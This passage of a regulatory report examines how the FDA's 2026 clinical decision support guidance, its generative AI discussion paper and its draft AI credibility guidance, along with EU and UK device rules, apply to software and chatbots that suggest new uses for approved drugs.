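| 4. Independent review | Let the professional check the basis, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | The program gives a score and no papers |

The first criterion is a particular problem for rare genetic diseases. The FDA counts a file of a patient's genetic variants as a pattern, so a program that reads the file and recommends drugs is a device, even if the drugs are approved for that patient. A program that starts from a diagnosis in the doctor's notes could avoid this.

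Only the criteria are law. The guidance is the FDA's non-binding interpretation of them, and law firms' articles about it are partly predictions of what the FDA will do. The agency issued the guidance without asking for public comment, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) suggests that opponents could challenge it in court for that reason.

### One recommendation or a list

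Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options. The law firm Covington points out that developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made sense. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

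Lawyers describe the legal effect differently. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, software that gives a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) says that such software still fails the third criterion but that the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. The guidance supports this second reading because it uses the term "enforcement discretion", a policy the agency can withdraw without a change in the law. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the policy, has since left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that departures of senior staff have made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

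The new policy probably does little for an untested drug, because such a drug is rarely the only clinically appropriate option. The FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate." A ranked list of treatment options meets the third criterion more easily, so developers have an odd incentive to show a doctor ten untested drugs instead of one. But none of the examples in the guidance involves an off-label use, and several specify drugs that the FDA has approved for the patient's condition.

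### Letting the doctor check the basis

The guidance illustrates what the fourth criterion requires with two programs that rank approved drugs for a patient based on results in a database of clinical studies. Neither is intended for urgent decisions.

| | Cancer program | Depression program |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Provided | Not provided |
| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
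| Warnings from the drug's label | Shown | Not shown |
| Status | Not a device | A device |

The cancer program also summarises the strength of each study, including how many patients it had and whether it was randomised. Developers of literature-reading tools could use this example almost as a specification.

The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, with results from any clinical studies that validated it. Hardly any system that suggests new drug uses has such results. A developer could honestly write that nobody has measured how often the suggestions are right, but the guidance is unclear on whether that would be enough.

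A doctor may not have time to check the suggestions. Ten suggestions with three papers each would take ten hours to review at 20 minutes a paper. The FDA recommends putting the most important information first, which helps. It also says that software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion. If a language model's answer came from its training data rather than the references it cites, a doctor who reads those references isn't reviewing the basis of the recommendation.

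### What counts as an accepted source

The FDA repeatedly says that the information behind a recommendation should come from "well-understood and accepted sources". In a footnote, it describes these as reflecting knowledge and practices that are "widely recognized and accepted" in medicine or science and supported by evidence. Its examples include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and textbooks.

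A new suggestion can pass or fail depending on whether the test applies to the papers behind it or to its conclusion. When Swanson proposed fish oil for Raynaud's disease in 1986, for example, each paper he drew on was an acceptable source, but none contained his conclusion, which was too new to be widely accepted.

The lenient reading has some support, because the footnote lists peer-reviewed literature without requiring that experts agree with each paper. The guidance's examples of non-devices also include software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers on related topics. But another example supports a stricter reading, because the FDA's enforcement discretion can cover software that predicts heart disease from ordinary measurements only if the software doesn't add genetic data without "established relevance" to the recommendation.

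Covington says that the FDA hasn't addressed tools that rely on emerging evidence. The strict reading seems safer for a program that tells a doctor that a drug may help a particular patient, because nobody has established the link between the drug and the disease. If the FDA took that view, a program could more easily show a new suggestion without device review as the evidence for it improved. It could show a treatment from a cancer guideline without review, for example, but not a knowledge-graph score.

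Passing the test wouldn't mean the suggestion is right. The Indian trial of leucovorin for autism, for example, was published in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it.

### One sentence in three settings

The same words, "drug X may treat disease Y", can have a different legal status depending on where they appear.

| Setting | What the US guidance settles | What people have to infer |
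|---|---|---|
| Research database, with no patient involved | Nothing directly, since it covers software for patient care | The database is probably not a device if its maker intends it only for research |
| Clinician's tool, with a patient's record open | The tool may match the record to peer-reviewed papers if the doctor can review the basis | Adding a new claim about treatment may make it a device |
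| Public chatbot | Software that gives patients treatment recommendations meets the definition of a device | A general chatbot may fall outside because its maker doesn't intend it for treatment |

Whether the research database is regulated depends on its maker's intention, which regulators can judge from advertising and other evidence as well as from a disclaimer. Every Cure says its scores are for research only. If it advertised them as a way for doctors to choose treatments, that disclaimer would be much less convincing.

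The safest version of the clinician's tool shows the doctor a few relevant papers and describes what each found. Once the software adds "drug X may treat disease Y", it makes a recommendation that may not appear in the papers, and the uncertainty about accepted sources applies. If the maker of drug X supplies the tool, drug-labelling rules may apply too. The decision support guidance does not cover those rules, but the FDA finalised separate guidance on apps that drug companies provide with prescription medicines, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps*.

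The guidance and actual practice differ most for chatbots. The guidance clearly excludes recommendations to patients from the exemption, although older FDA policies excuse some low-risk patient software. Yet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. The most likely explanation is intended use, because a company can argue that it sells a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI already states in its terms that its services aren't for diagnosis or treatment. The argument would be weaker for a company that promoted its chatbot as a way to find treatments.

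As a result, the sentence may get the least scrutiny where readers are least able to check it. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI, which writes text or creates images.

The FDA raised the problem in a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering rating software separately on how independently it acts and on how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. The agency also asks about conversations that become more directive as they go on. For example, a chatbot might begin with "drug X may treat disease Y" and recommend a dose six questions later.

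The paper also describes testing such software somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with exams and then supervised work. One option is a "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on real cases but nobody acts on its answers. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit a suggestion tool only if somebody followed up its suggestions, most of which take years to test.

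None of this is policy yet, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only and isn't even draft guidance. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. US agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, as FDA (2026) explains, so a search for updates should include both terms.

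### AI used in a drug application

A third set of recommendations, FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that helps produce the evidence for a drug's approval. It describes how to show that such a model is credible, meaning that there is good evidence for trusting it to do one particular job. It excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover the score that first linked drug X to disease Y. It also doesn't settle whether a model is a medical device.

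The draft would apply if, for example, a company sought approval of lenalidomide for Rosai–Dorfman disease and used AI to pick a comparison group from old hospital records. The seven steps might look like this:

| Step | In this example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Do patients improve more with lenalidomide than without it? |
| 2. Define the model's role | It finds similar patients who never took the drug |
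| 3. Assess the risk | High, if approval depends on the comparison and nobody checks the model's choices |
| 4. Plan the tests | Compare its choices with those of specialists who read the same records |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the comparison on records the model hasn't seen |
| 6. Document the results | Report the errors and any departures from the plan |
| 7. Decide whether the model is good enough | If not, give it a smaller role or add other evidence |

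The risk depends on what the model is used for, so the same model would need less testing if specialists reviewed every patient it picked. The US health department still listed the document as a draft in July 2026, and the FDA marks it "not for implementation". Companies can follow it voluntarily, but it isn't the agency's settled position.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, so an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

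EU guidance excludes software that only offers scientific literature or general treatment information and isn't directed at individual patients. This exclusion probably covers the research database but not the clinician's tool, because the tool uses one patient's record to suggest a treatment. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that prescribing software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect interactions or excessive doses, even though it only informs the doctor. For the chatbot, the answer again depends mainly on what its maker says it is for.

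The EU's AI Act adds to the requirements of the device rules for AI systems it classes as "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an independent assessment. That would include most AI tools that suggest treatments for individual patients. Their makers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

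| Date in the AI Act as passed in 2024 | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the last date to as late as August 2028, so developers should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date. A month later it proposed looser device rules, including lower risk classes for some software. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, but developers who also invite patients to search their database for treatments couldn't easily claim that exemption.

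### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

The British approach is closer to the American one than the EU's is. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has advised that software might not count as a medical device if it only provides information and the clinician relies on their own knowledge to decide. Software that applies automated reasoning to a patient's data usually does count. So the rules would probably cover the clinician's tool but not the research database. Under the 2002 rules, though, much decision support software is in the lowest risk class, where the maker declares that it complies and no independent body checks the claim.

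The MHRA has said it wants to move some software into higher classes. It also runs the AI Airlock programme, in which developers test products with regulators before full approval. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

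### Do the 2026 US changes help patients?

The case for the changes is strongest for suggestions that already have good trial data, such as Every Cure's "unsung heroes". A small nonprofit might never build a tool to tell doctors about them if it first had to pay for a device application. Under the new policy, such a tool could give a single recommendation when the evidence supports only one, without adding worse options for legal reasons. It could also describe its methods in a brief summary that doctors will read. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software.

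They also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses can do harm if nobody has properly validated it. Developers can decide for themselves that their product meets the criteria and start selling it, so doctors may use the software before anyone finds an error in that judgement. Doctors are also less likely to spot a weakness when developers disclose less detail.

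Much depends on whether doctors actually review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Cooley criticises the agency for supporting this concern with a single paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The criticism is fair, but recent experiments with doctors support the concern, especially about wrong answers that come with plausible references.

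For new drug suggestions, the changes probably matter less than either side implies. Covington doesn't consider them a fundamental shift, and the new tolerance for single recommendations will seldom cover an untested drug. The larger gap is in advice to patients, which the January guidance did not change. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA could address much of Abinader's concern without adding to the Chamber's by stating when a general chatbot's treatment advice makes it a device.
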